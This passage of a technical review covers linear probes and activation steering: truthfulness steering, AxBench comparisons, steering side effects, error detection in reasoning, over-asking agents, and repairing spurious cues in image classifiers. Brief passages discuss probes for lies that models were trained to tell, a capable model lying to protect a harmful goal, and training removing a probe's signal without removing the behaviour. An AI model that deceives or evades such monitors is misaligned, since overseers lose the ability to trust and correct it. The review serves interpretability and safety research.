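The detector results are consistent with the argument but do not confirm it. The near-chance results on trained lies are what one would expect if the probes read a correlate, but also if training had moved the concept to another direction or shifted the scores past the threshold. The AUROC figures suggest that the scores did shift. Some labels may also be wrong, since written reasoning is imperfect evidence of a belief. The Gemini results show that a probe can fail for reasons other than reading a correlate. The linear probe missed 99 per cent of attacks in long prompts because it averaged over too many words. A better way of combining the scores fixed this, which proof that Gemini uses the concept would not have done.

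Some earlier results suggest that a detector can work without reading something the model uses. When Ghosh's models took on the persona of a scholar from 1500, a truth probe at the point of answering still tracked their answers closely, although its direction accounted for little of the persona's effect on those answers. A correlate can evidently survive a considerable change of conditions. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, however, the probe's reading and the model's answer diverged. Klein chooses among probes by their accuracy on cases where the concept and a correlate disagree. This precaution is less demanding than a causal test, but it covers only known correlates, so evidence of use would be most valuable for guarding against unknown ones.

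A direct test would take many probes that are equally good at detecting lies told on request, use patching to measure how much each probe's direction affects the model's answer, and check whether the probes with larger effects are better at detecting lies the model was trained to tell. The nearest work that Orgad and colleagues mention is on predicting a model's own errors. Huang and colleagues (2025) used internal mechanisms to identify failures on unfamiliar inputs, and Li and colleagues (2025) used them to predict errors on unfamiliar kinds of data. Both studies bear on whether knowledge of a mechanism carries over to new conditions, but neither compares used and unused directions as lie detectors.

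An operator relying on the weak hope does not need this evidence if they can test the detector on inputs like those it will be used on, and test it again when those inputs change. Google DeepMind could test its probe for cyberattacks this way because it could write a million-token prompt containing an attack and check the probe's output. Nobody can yet run such a test for the case that most worries Cooney and colleagues, a highly capable model that has acquired a harmful goal and lies to protect it, because there are no known examples to test on.

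## Correcting outputs while the model runs

A detector can warn that an answer is probably wrong, but someone still has to correct it. A probe can help with this in two ways. Steering adds a vector to the activation while the model runs,

h' = h + αv,

where v is the probe direction or another direction for the concept, and α sets the strength. Triggering leaves the activation alone and uses the probe's score to decide when to take another step, such as asking the model to try again.

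Steering along the probe direction always raises the probe's own score, so a better score is no evidence of a better answer. The answer improves only if later layers use v in the right way. Triggering doesn't need the direction to affect the output, but it does need a second attempt that is better than the first. Suppose a probe flags W wrong answers and R right ones, and a retry fixes a fraction p of the wrong ones and spoils a fraction q of the right ones. The number of right answers then changes by

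pW − qR.

If W is 36, R is 6, p is 0.1 and q is 0.2, the gain is 3.6 − 1.2 = 2.4 answers. Eliminating every false alarm would raise the gain only to 3.6, because retries fix only a tenth of the wrong answers.

### Steering towards truthful answers

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) reported the best-known early success with steering. It tested LLaMA-7B and two models derived from it, Alpaca and Vicuna, on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people with common misconceptions tend to get wrong. The researchers trained a linear probe on each attention head, a component that carries information from one word to another, to tell true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3 per cent accuracy. The researchers then chose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and added ασθ to the output of each one at every word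 the model generated. Here θ is the direction for truth in that head, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and α sets the strength of the intervention.

A model could be perfectly truthful by always replying "I have no comment", so the main score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness. The intervention raised this score from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent for Alpaca and from 51.5 to 74.0 per cent for Vicuna. It also reduced Vicuna's informativeness from about 93 to 84 per cent, calculated by dividing the main score by the truthfulness score. As the researchers increased the intervention's strength on LLaMA-7B, the main score rose and then fell.

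They also compared the intervention with ordinary methods on LLaMA-7B, giving each method 5 per cent of the questions to learn from. The original model scored 30.5 per cent. Fine-tuning raised this to 36.1, the intervention to 43.5, and putting example questions and answers in the prompt to 49.5. Combining the examples with the intervention gave 51.4, so the intervention added little once the prompt contained examples. It also raised multiple-choice accuracy on three other question sets by 1.5 to 4.7 points, without being adjusted for them.

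The probes were more useful for choosing the heads than for choosing the direction to push them. In a separate comparison, pushing along the probe weights raised the combined score from 30.5 to 34.8 per cent, pushing along the difference between the class averages raised it to 42.3, and pushing in a random direction raised it to 31.2. This fits the earlier finding that the best direction for reading a concept is often not the best one for changing the output. However, pushing along the difference between the averages also disturbed the model's predictions on ordinary text more, so part of its advantage may come from a stronger push.

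### Detection and steering on AxBench

TruthfulQA covers only one concept, while *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. A language model wrote passages expressing each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Every method learned from at most 144 labelled examples per concept.

In the detection test, the methods had to recognise passages that expressed the concept. Some of the passages that didn't express it used a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while expressing the concept. A language model then rated the response 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes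 the score 0. The researchers chose the best steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

| Method (Wu and colleagues) | Detection, AUROC | Steering, score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
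| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts alone | 0.914 | – |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Fine-tuning, best of three kinds | – | 0.741 |

The difference of means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 detected concepts best, and their scores did not differ significantly. A classifier that only counted words did almost as well, which means that many of these concepts were easy to recognise without looking inside the model.

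Prompting ranked first at steering, followed by three kinds of fine-tuning and then ReFT-r1. The linear probe ranked second of twelve methods at detection but eleventh of twelve at steering. Choosing autoencoder features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but not steering. The gap between prompting and ReFT-r1 depended on the model. At the earlier layer of the 2B model, prompting scored 0.698 and ReFT-r1 0.633, but on the 9B model prompting scored about 1.07 and ReFT-r1 no more than 0.630. For every steering method, stronger steering made the responses less relevant to the instruction.

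Newer steering methods perform about as well as prompting and fine-tuning on parts of the benchmark. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report that autoencoder features come close to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, if researchers select and label the features with supervision. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained an intervention to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations. The intervention beat prompting at one layer of each model, although the 2B model's answers became noticeably less relevant. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), a trained "shift adapter" scored 0.867 on Gemma-2-2B and LoRA scored 0.914. LoRA had scored at most 0.641 on that model in the original study, so the set-up can matter as much as the method.

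The ranking also depends on how good the user needs the responses to be. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) counted only concepts for which the responses reached a minimum rating for fluency and relevance. A minimum of 1.0 made little difference, but above 1.2 scores fell sharply, and the methods with the strongest steering effects lost the most. By 1.7, no concept met the minimum under every method.

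None of these newer results comes from steering along a plain probe's weights, so they do not overturn the probe's poor results. But AxBench may provide little evidence about broad behaviours such as honesty. Its concepts come from descriptions of autoencoder features, and *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that these are often very specific.

### Side effects

Steering a feature may change other concepts as well as the intended one, even if the feature responds only to the intended concept. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using artificial sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most features responded to only one of the four concepts, although each concept was usually spread over several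 features.

To test this, they set the best feature for each concept to five times its highest value in the training data. Probes on the model's last layer then measured how much the log-odds of every concept changed. The researchers define a feature's selectivity as

selectivity = |change in the target concept| / sum of |changes in the other concepts|.

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and autoencoder. At 0.25, the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one. This sum covers every value of the other three concepts, so many small changes can make it large. The push is also strong enough to take the feature far outside its normal range. Some features were much more selective than the average.

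When the researchers steered two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Each feature must therefore affect several concepts by itself, and the side effects did not come from features interfering with each other. Choosing vectors that point in different directions may not prevent the side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) cites similar evidence from Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, who found that making steering vectors perpendicular did not stop them from interfering with each other's behaviours.

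Pushing a model along a probe direction can also have side effects. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict what kind of event would come next in a story a model was writing. They pushed OLMo-3.1-32B along the probe direction for "social" events, which change the relationships between characters. At one strength, the share of social events rose by 17 percentage points, and pushing the other way lowered it by 24. Doubling the strength increased these effects to 26 and 33 points, but 7 of the 100 stories pushed towards social events then contained no events at all. The push also changed how often other kinds of event occurred.

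The same procedure failed on Gemma-4-31B, although probes predicted its next events at least as well overall as they predicted the other model's. Pushing in either direction made social events rarer, and many of the stories degenerated. Jung and colleagues tested only two models and a limited range of settings, so a different layer might have worked for Gemma.

### Detecting a reasoning error without being able to fix it

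A fixed vector may be poorly suited to correcting reasoning, because the right next step differs from problem to problem. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on an arithmetic puzzle in which it combines six numbers to reach a target and can backtrack after a mistake. By the end of an attempt, probes could predict whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.94. The researchers tried steering with probe weights, differences of means, and vectors trained directly to make correct answers more likely, but none of these consistently improved the model's reasoning. The failure of the trained vectors suggests that the problem was not just a poor choice of direction.

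In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) tried steering and triggering on mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe distinguished wrong solutions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.95. Reducing the activation's component along the probe direction raised accuracy by at most 3 points in that model and 4 points in a 7B model, but the strongest setting lowered the 3B model's accuracy by 6 points.

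They also generated 12 solutions to each problem and kept the one that the probe scored as least likely to be wrong. This gave the 3B model an accuracy of 62 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for choosing at random and 75 per cent for choosing the most common answer. At least one of the 12 solutions was right for 88 per cent of the problems, which is the highest accuracy that any way of choosing among them could have reached.

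A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 can still be bad at choosing among solutions to one problem, because much of that AUROC may come from separating hard problems from easy ones. The choice requires telling right solutions from wrong ones at the same level of difficulty. On that comparison, the average scores of right and wrong solutions differed by only 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the probe rates the wrong solution as worse only about 65 per cent of the time.

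Asking the models to revise every solution lowered accuracy by 3 points. When the researchers requested revisions only for solutions they knew to be wrong, the 3B model's accuracy rose by just 1 point, from 60 to 61 per cent. In this case, R in the formula above is zero and p is about 1/40. A perfect detector would not have helped much, because the model could rarely correct its own mistakes.

### Three responses to a faulty step

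Detecting that a particular earlier step is faulty might help a system correct its output. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, built arithmetic problems with two to four steps and planted a wrong answer at one step. Across five model set-ups, probes detected the corrupted context with an AUROC above 0.98. The same probes did only about as well as chance at predicting whether the error would make the final answer wrong, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53.

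When the probe fired, the system re-prompted the model to recheck its work, regenerated the previous step, or sampled four versions of the current step and kept the one with the lowest error score. The table shows total results for Qwen2.5-3B over five types of planted error. A "rescued" answer changed from wrong to right, and a "broken" one from right to wrong.

| Response, 65 problems (Goel and colleagues) | Rescued | Broken | Change in accuracy, points |
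|---|---|---|---|
| Re-prompt | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Regenerate the previous step | 21 | 16 | +7.7 |
| Sample alternatives | 4 | 1 | +4.6 |

Neither gain is statistically convincing. If a response were equally likely to rescue or break an answer, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 16 would occur about half the time, and one at least as uneven as 4 to 1 more than a third of the time. Sampling alternatives broke fewer answers, and on Llama-3.1-8B it rescued four and broke none, but it required about ten times as much compute.

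Regenerating the previous step worked best when the planted error was a wrong unit, where it corrected seven wrong answers and made one correct answer wrong. When the error was a percentage taken from the wrong base, it corrected two answers and made four wrong. Goel and colleagues suggest choosing how to respond based on the type of error, but they don't yet have a classifier for identifying the type, and each type had only 9 to 16 examples.

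The probe fired on at least 96 per cent of the problems with planted errors, including those the model would have answered correctly anyway. On these problems, a system that always regenerated the step would have done about as well, though the probe could still save work by leaving correct steps alone. No response to the planted errors could have raised accuracy much, because planting one typically lowered it by only 4 to 8 percentage points. The models answered only 23 to 31 per cent of the problems correctly even without a planted error, so most wrong answers had some other cause. Regenerating the step cut the share of problems on which the probe fired to between 32 and 39 per cent, but accuracy did not rise by a similar amount.

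### An agent that asks too often

In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) combined the two approaches by using probes to decide when to steer. They studied AI agents that ask unnecessary questions. For example, a user says "Ship the Sam draft now", the workspace contains one draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which draft the user means. Every clear request was paired with an ambiguous one that had the same wording but different items in the workspace. A fixed rule labelled each unnecessary question as a case where a supervisor would step in, and two human annotators agreed closely with its labels.

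The researchers screened 13 model families and kept five that sometimes asked a question and sometimes acted when a request was clear. Four of these asked unnecessary questions in 84 to 90 per cent of cases, and the fifth, Phi-4, in 36 per cent. At the best layers, probes predicted whether the agent would ask or act with an AUROC of at least 0.997. But a classifier using only information from the prompt, such as its words and the position of the right item, reached 0.93 to 0.99 on Qwen. The prompt also fully determined each agent's reply, so the probe's accuracy was weak evidence that it had found the mechanism behind the decision.

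To test whether the direction affects what the agent does, Zavattari and colleagues changed the activation's value along it just before the agent replied. The milder change set the value to the average for cases where the agent acted. The stronger change went past that average by the distance between it and the average for cases where the agent asked. For example, if the average was −2 for asking and 2 for acting, the milder change would set the value to 2 and the stronger one to 6.

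| Unnecessary questions turned into actions, % (Zavattari and colleagues) | Milder change | Stronger change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20 | 97 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 83 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 20 | 72 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 16 | 95 |
| Phi-4 | 75 | 100 |

Random directions changed no decisions at these layers, but the researchers tested them only with the milder recipe, which barely moves the activation along a random direction. The stronger results therefore lack a control that moves the activation equally far. Still, the patched Qwen agent acted on the correct item in 95 per cent of cases, which would be unlikely if the push only disrupted the model.

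A second probe read whether the request was ambiguous. In every family except Phi-4, it usually read the request as clear even when the agent went on to ask. Changing this reading had almost no effect in the two models tested. Pushing it towards "clear" removed at most one of 74 unnecessary questions in Qwen and none of 76 in Gemma. Pushing it towards "ambiguous" made the agents ask in only one of 25 cases where they had acted. Both probes worked well, but only the decision probe gave a direction that could correct the behaviour. The agent might still use information about ambiguity that the ambiguity probe's direction misses. In Phi-4, requests that led to unnecessary questions scored much closer to "ambiguous", so better recognition of clear requests might help there.

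The ambiguity probe was still useful for deciding when to steer. The researchers applied steering towards acting only when this probe classified the request as clear and the other probe predicted that Qwen would ask a question. In three runs of 200 new requests, this reduced total failures from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. Telling the agent in its prompt not to ask unnecessary questions made a supervisor step in slightly more often in every run. This is a weak test of prompting because it used one instruction on a 3-billion-parameter model.

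The correction also introduced some errors. In three runs with about 100 ambiguous requests each, the agent acted without asking on 11, 8 and 9 requests, up from 8, 6 and 5 without the correction. The study's measure of the supervisor's workload counts such an action the same as an unnecessary question, although sending the wrong draft could do far more harm.

In Gemma, pushing along a different direction worked better than pushing along the probe direction. The researchers calculated this direction as the difference between the model's average activations when they told it always to ask and when they told it never to ask. With the milder change, pushing along this direction turned all 76 unnecessary questions into actions, compared with only 9 for the probe direction. With the same trigger, it also reduced the supervisor's workload by 89 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for the probe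 direction. The researchers concluded that the trigger made the correction selective, while the best direction to push along varied between models.

Steering requires access to the activations on every request, so Zavattari and colleagues also tried to train the correction into the weights. In Qwen, changing only the layers around the steering site worked in all three runs, while changing every layer made the agent ask too few legitimate questions. In Gemma, OLMo and Nemo, changing only the nearby layers failed, and changing every layer usually worked. They had written down two rules for predicting which approach would suit a model, but both failed on new models.

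Some failures don't need a correction inside the model. The team had planned to study agents that repeated a question after the user had answered it, which happened in 45 to 67 per cent of cases across three models. They found that the second prompt left out the agent's earlier question. Including it eliminated the repetition in both models they retested.

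## Debugging: finding and repairing reliance on the wrong concept

Steering corrects one output at a time, but an engineer whose network relies on the wrong concept would rather find that concept and stop the network from using it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical case, in which an engineer receives a network trained to detect arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the images. Such a network can do well on scans from the hospital that supplied its training data and fail on scans from elsewhere.

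### A hospital tag, from suspicion to repair

To study such faults, Adebayo and colleagues created them. In one case they pasted the tag "MGH" onto hand X-rays of pre-pubertal children, then trained a network to estimate age groups from the altered data. A small invented network shows what an engineer would have to do about it. Its activation is (a, m), where a is 1 if the bones look pre-pubertal and −1 if they look older, and m is 1 if the scan has a tag and 0 if it doesn't. The network answers "pre-pubertal" when

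F = 2a + 3m

is above zero. Without a tag, the bones decide the answer. With a tag, F is at least 1, so the answer is always "pre-pubertal". If only pre-pubertal children's scans have tags, the network gets every scan right, and an ordinary test reveals nothing.

Someone therefore has to suspect the tag and collect scans with and without it. The direction they find depends on which scans they compare. Suppose half of the children are pre-pubertal, and tags appear on half of their scans and on no others. All tagged scans then show pre-pubertal bones, while most untagged scans show older ones, so the difference between the two average activations is (4/3, 1), which mixes bones with tags. Comparing tagged and untagged scans from just the pre-pubertal children gives (0, 1), which is the tag alone.

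A probe trained on these scans will show that the tag is decodable, but the engineer still has to test whether the network uses it. The simplest test is to paste the tag onto other scans. Adebayo and colleagues add the tag to untagged images that the network doesn't assign to the tagged class, and measure the fraction that switch to that class, which they call the spurious score. They treat a network as relying on the tag if the score is above 0.85, and as sound if it is below 0.1 for every cue and class. The invented network scores 1. This test needs no probe, so a probe is more useful for cues that are hard to paste into an image, and for the repair.

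One repair sets every activation's value along the tag direction to the average for untagged scans. With the direction (0, 1), this sets m to 0, and the network classifies every scan by the bones. With the mixed direction (4/3, 1), the same repair makes the network classify every pre-pubertal scan as older, with or without a tag.

The last step is to test the repaired network on data where the cue is reversed, such as equal numbers of tagged scans of older children and untagged scans of pre-pubertal ones. The good repair raises accuracy on these scans from 50 to 100 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary scans is 100 per cent both before and after the repair. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) points out that in real networks a successful repair may even lower accuracy on ordinary data. This is because the cue helps on data where it still accompanies the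 right answer.

### Explaining a mistake with concept vectors

An engineer who has no particular suspect can start from the network's mistakes. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, look for the smallest change in concepts that would correct a misclassified image. They first train a linear classifier for each of many concepts, which gives a bank of concept vectors c₁, c₂ and so on. For an image with activation h and correct class y, they then choose weights w that minimise

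−log p(y | h + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …) + α Σ|wᵢ| + β‖w‖.

The first term is small when the changed activation gives the correct class a high probability. The other two keep the weights small and most of them near zero, so that the explanation involves only a few concepts. The method also limits each weight so that it cannot add a concept that the classifier already detects in the image, remove one that it doesn't detect, or add more of a concept than its training examples contained. In the invented network, a tagged scan of an older child has the activation (−1, 1) and F = 1, which gives the wrong answer. A weight of −1 on the tag lowers F to −2 and corrects it, so the tag would appear in the explanation with a negative weight.

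Abid and colleagues tested the method on 20 networks with planted correlations. Each network learned to recognise five kinds of animal from images in which one kind always appeared with the same object or setting, such as dogs in snow. They then collected misclassified images of that animal without the planted concept and checked whether the concept was among the three highest-scoring in their bank of 168, which would rarely happen by chance.

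| Method (Abid and colleagues) | Planted concept in top three, % |
|---|---|
| Conceptual counterfactuals | 95 |
| The same idea, one concept at a time | 91 |
| CoCoX, an earlier counterfactual method | 73 |
| Conceptual counterfactuals on networks without the planted correlation | 4 |
| Random choice | 2 |
| Derivative along each concept vector, as in TCAV | 0.3 |

The result for networks without the planted correlation matters because it came from the same images. The method was evidently detecting something about the faulty networks, not just the absence of snow around the dogs. It also found the planted concept in most scenarios when only about 20 per cent of the animal's training images contained it.

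But a concept that would correct a mistake did not necessarily cause it. In one scenario, every elephant in the training data appeared with a building. The network misclassified 18 per cent of elephants with a building and 28 per cent of those without one, so many of the mistakes probably had another cause. The method still ranked "building" among the top three concepts for all of them.

Abid and colleagues took a network trained to detect collapsed lungs in frontal chest X-rays and gave it side views from another hospital. For all 150 misclassified side views they examined, the concept "lateral view" had the most negative score. A second network classified 114 skin conditions. Its training data for allergic contact dermatitis included 259 images of the lightest skin tones and only 24 of the darkest. On 23 of the 24 dark-skin images of this condition that it got wrong, "dark skin type" was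 among the three most negative concepts. Both findings suggest collecting the missing kind of image. However, the skin network classified only 20 per cent of all images correctly, so skin tone is unlikely to explain all 23 mistakes.

### When nobody has thought of the cue

The animal experiments used a bank that contained the planted concept. An engineer wouldn't have had to suspect snow in particular, as long as someone had included it in the bank. When Abid and colleagues removed the planted concept, the method usually returned related ones. For dogs with beds, the top five included "sofa", "bedclothes" and "headboard". For dogs in snow, the top five were "mountain", "car", "dog", "minibike" and "headlight". An engineer might not guess snow from that list.

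Adebayo and colleagues tested this situation with heatmaps of influential pixels, TCAV, and rankings of influential training images. They planted a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. TCAV revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes, but not on the blur, when the engineer knew which cue to test. If the engineer tested only ordinary clinical concepts, the scores of faulty and sound networks did not differ significantly, so the engineer could not detect the problem. TCAV produced fewer false positives than the heatmaps, which often highlighted a tag even when the network ignored it.

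They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants had been warned about possible spurious cues.

| Median recommendation (Adebayo and colleagues) | No warning: sound network | No warning: faulty network | Warning: sound network | Warning: faulty network |
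|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective without a warning. The medians are slightly more encouraging, because TCAV and heatmaps lowered the faulty network's rating by a point even for people without a warning. But a network rated 3 might still be used in a hospital. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which proposes another way to compare explanations of faulty and sound networks, argues that some methods may detect unknown cues after all.

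Anders and colleagues look for unknown cues without a list of concepts. They compute a heatmap for every training image in a class, group similar heatmaps automatically, and inspect the groups that stand out. They found that a standard image classifier treated a grey border with a watermark as a sign of a mountain bike. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct groups contained good pictures of trunks, and only the third showed that the network was responding to bare male torsos. The method narrows the search, but someone who knows the subject still has to decide which patterns are illegitimate.

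### The explanation depends on the examples

Even when the list includes the right concept, the answer can change with the images used to define that concept. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) explained the same scene classifier twice, using concept labels from two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. The most important concepts for "hockey arena" included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink" with ADE20k, but were "plaything" and "road" with Pascal.

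Concept vectors for TCAV differed too. For 32 concepts that probes detected well in both collections, the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, so they were almost perpendicular. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections caused this. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12 per cent of Pascal images but only 0.5 per cent of ADE20k images. Noise in the classifier weights may also explain some of the disagreement.

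For the hospital tag, this means collecting scans that resemble those the network trained on, rather than taking tags from any convenient source. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend the same for concept explanations in general, and they recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn. In their tests, classifiers had much more trouble recognising common concepts than the scenes those concepts were supposed to explain. One method explained "bathroom" by "toilet", "shower" and three other concepts. All five were harder to learn than "bathroom", which makes it doubtful that the network recognises a bathroom by first recognising its contents.

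### Removing a cue from a trained network

Anders and colleagues offer two ways to repair a network once they have a unit vector v for the cue. The first is the projection used on the invented network. It needs no further training, but it gives the network no chance to learn better features in place of the cue, so they see it mainly as a way to estimate how well the network performs without the cue. The second adds the cue to activations from every class and continues training, so that the cue no longer helps to tell the classes apart.

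Anders and colleagues tried projection on a network that classifies skin lesions. In its training data, colourful plasters appeared only next to one kind of benign mole, so the network might misclassify a cancer beside a plaster as a harmless mole. Adding the plaster vector to the activations at one layer lowered the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.30, and projection raised it back to 0.96. This recovery is limited evidence for the repair, because projection removes whatever was added along the vector and so could succeed even if the vector represented something other than plasters. Anders and colleagues acknowledge this problem and used heatmaps to check the vector. At the layer where the repair worked best, the heatmaps showed the network relying less on the plasters and more on the moles.

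Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, instead penalise the network for being sensitive to the cue. They freeze the layers up to the one with the vector, so that its direction keeps its meaning, and retrain the layers above with an extra loss,

(∇F(h)·v)².

The penalty is the square of the derivative that TCAV measures. In the invented network, the derivative along the tag direction is 3, so the penalty is 9. Training can remove the penalty by reducing the weight on m to zero, which leaves F = 2a.

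To test the repairs, the researchers planted cues in one class of the training images. The cue was extra brightness in hand X-rays and a barely visible message hidden in the pixel values in photographs of skin lesions. They then measured accuracy on test images without the cue and on test images with the cue added to every class. All the networks, including the unrepaired ones, received the same amount of further training.

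| Accuracy, % (Dreyer and colleagues) | No repair: no cue | No repair: cue added | Projection: no cue | Projection: cue added | Penalty: no cue | Penalty: cue added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, VGG-16 | 78.8 | 49.8 | 78.9 | 77.4 | 78.8 | 77.7 |
| Hand X-rays, ResNet-18 | 75.1 | 46.3 | 75.0 | 70.7 | 71.1 | 74.2 |
| Hand X-rays, EfficientNet-B0 | 78.2 | 44.3 | 65.2 | 35.1 | 77.6 | 70.3 |
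| Skin lesions, VGG-16 | 76.2 | 34.9 | 75.1 | 49.0 | 74.3 | 57.0 |
| Skin lesions, ResNet-18 | 81.8 | 56.8 | 60.8 | 59.9 | 78.5 | 71.2 |
| Skin lesions, EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2 | 62.9 | 19.7 | 29.6 | 78.7 | 75.6 |

On hand X-rays, adding the brightness cue lowered the unrepaired VGG-16 network's accuracy by 29 percentage points, and either repair recovered nearly all of that loss. But projection badly damaged EfficientNet-B0, especially on skin lesions, where accuracy on clean images fell from 84.2 to 19.7 per cent. The penalty was more reliable, giving the best or equal-best accuracy with the cue added in every experiment, though it reduced accuracy on the clean images in the table by up to 5.5 points. Dreyer and colleagues expect some loss, because the vector for a cue may overlap with features needed for correct classification.

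They also compared the penalty with an older method that discourages a network from using marked pixels. The older method left VGG-16's accuracy on hand X-rays with the cue at 49.8 per cent. The cue was extra brightness across the whole image, so there was no region to mark. A concept vector needs only a label for each image. The penalty can also apply to a single class. After planting a timestamp in photographs of tench, a kind of fish, the researchers made the network ignore timestamps when recognising tench while still letting it use similar features to recognise digital clocks.

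The choice of vector strongly affected the repair. Dreyer and colleagues measured how activations changed when they added a cue to an image, then compared this change with several concept vectors. In VGG-16, the difference of class means had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average change, while vectors from classifier weights stayed below 0.6. The difference of means also gave the best repairs. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) accordingly recommends using classifier weights to find images that contain a cue, and a pattern vector to remove the cue's influence. The same distinction between filters (classifier weights) and patterns matters for steering. The paper's procedure repeats the cycle of finding, modelling, repairing and re-testing, because a network may rely on more than one cue.

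### Using concepts as a training signal

A probe's score can also enter the training objective directly. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, applied this idea to reward models, the networks that score a language model's responses during training. Reward models learn from human preferences and often favour answers that agree with the user. Papadatos and Freedman trained a probe on a reward model's activations to detect sycophantic responses, then subtracted its score S from the reward R:

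new reward = R − λS.

Suppose a flattering response has a reward of 2 and a sycophancy score of 3, and a frank one has a reward of 1.5 and a score of −1. With λ at 0.5, the new rewards are 0.5 and 2, so the frank response now has the higher reward.

To measure the effect, they asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems, sometimes adding that the user liked or disliked the poem. The model generated up to 32 responses to each request, and they kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion with the original reward, and less with the new one.

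This experiment only selected among responses and did not change the language model's weights. Papadatos and Freedman left the trade-off between less sycophancy and general performance for later work. Training a model on the new reward would optimise harder against the probe, which they note may be brittle. Training against a probe can remove the signal it detects without removing the behaviour. A repaired model therefore needs a behavioural test, such as the poem test, as well as a new probe score.

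Training can also encourage a model to use the right concepts. *ConceptCoder* (Rahman, Tong and Le, 2026) trains language models to find security flaws in computer code. Finding a memory leak, for example, requires checking whether the program releases all the memory it allocates. The researchers defined seven concepts for such checks, including "memory allocation", "memory free" and "bounds check", and wrote a program to label every statement in the training code. They trained models first to recognise the concepts, then to recognise concepts and flaws together. The part of the model that predicts flaws receives the concept predictions as input, so the model's answer depends on them by design.

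Concept training raised the average F1 score across nine open models with up to 8 billion parameters to 72.2, compared with 66.3 for ordinary fine-tuning. F1 combines the share of flaws a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. On a broader dataset with 134 types of flaw, the score rose from 55.1 to 58.5, although the concepts came from only four of those types. When Rahman and colleagues probed the trained models, those that had gained the most in concept recognition had generally gained the most in finding flaws. Nine models are too few to establish that better concept recognition caused the improvement, but the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning shows that concept training helped.

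### Repairing the data

If a few training images were responsible for a bad concept, an engineer could delete them and retrain. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, tested whether concepts depend on a small set of images. They trained image classifiers on a tenth of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and probed them for two concepts, "snake" and a boundary between a finely detailed area and a smooth one. They then used an attribution method called TRAK to estimate how much each training image had contributed to the probe's predictions.

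Konz and colleagues removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 most influential images, retrained the classifiers from scratch, and trained new probes. Probe accuracy at the layer they tested did not change for either concept, even with 10,000 images removed. The training data contained only about 2,200 pictures of snakes, so most of those 10,000 images must have shown something else. The researchers conclude that a network learns a concept from many examples and that no single example is essential.

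The evidence is limited to two concepts, one type of network and one attribution method. The test set for the boundary concept had only 20 images, so a small change in accuracy could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result suggests that deleting a concept's most influential images is not a reliable way to remove that concept from a network.

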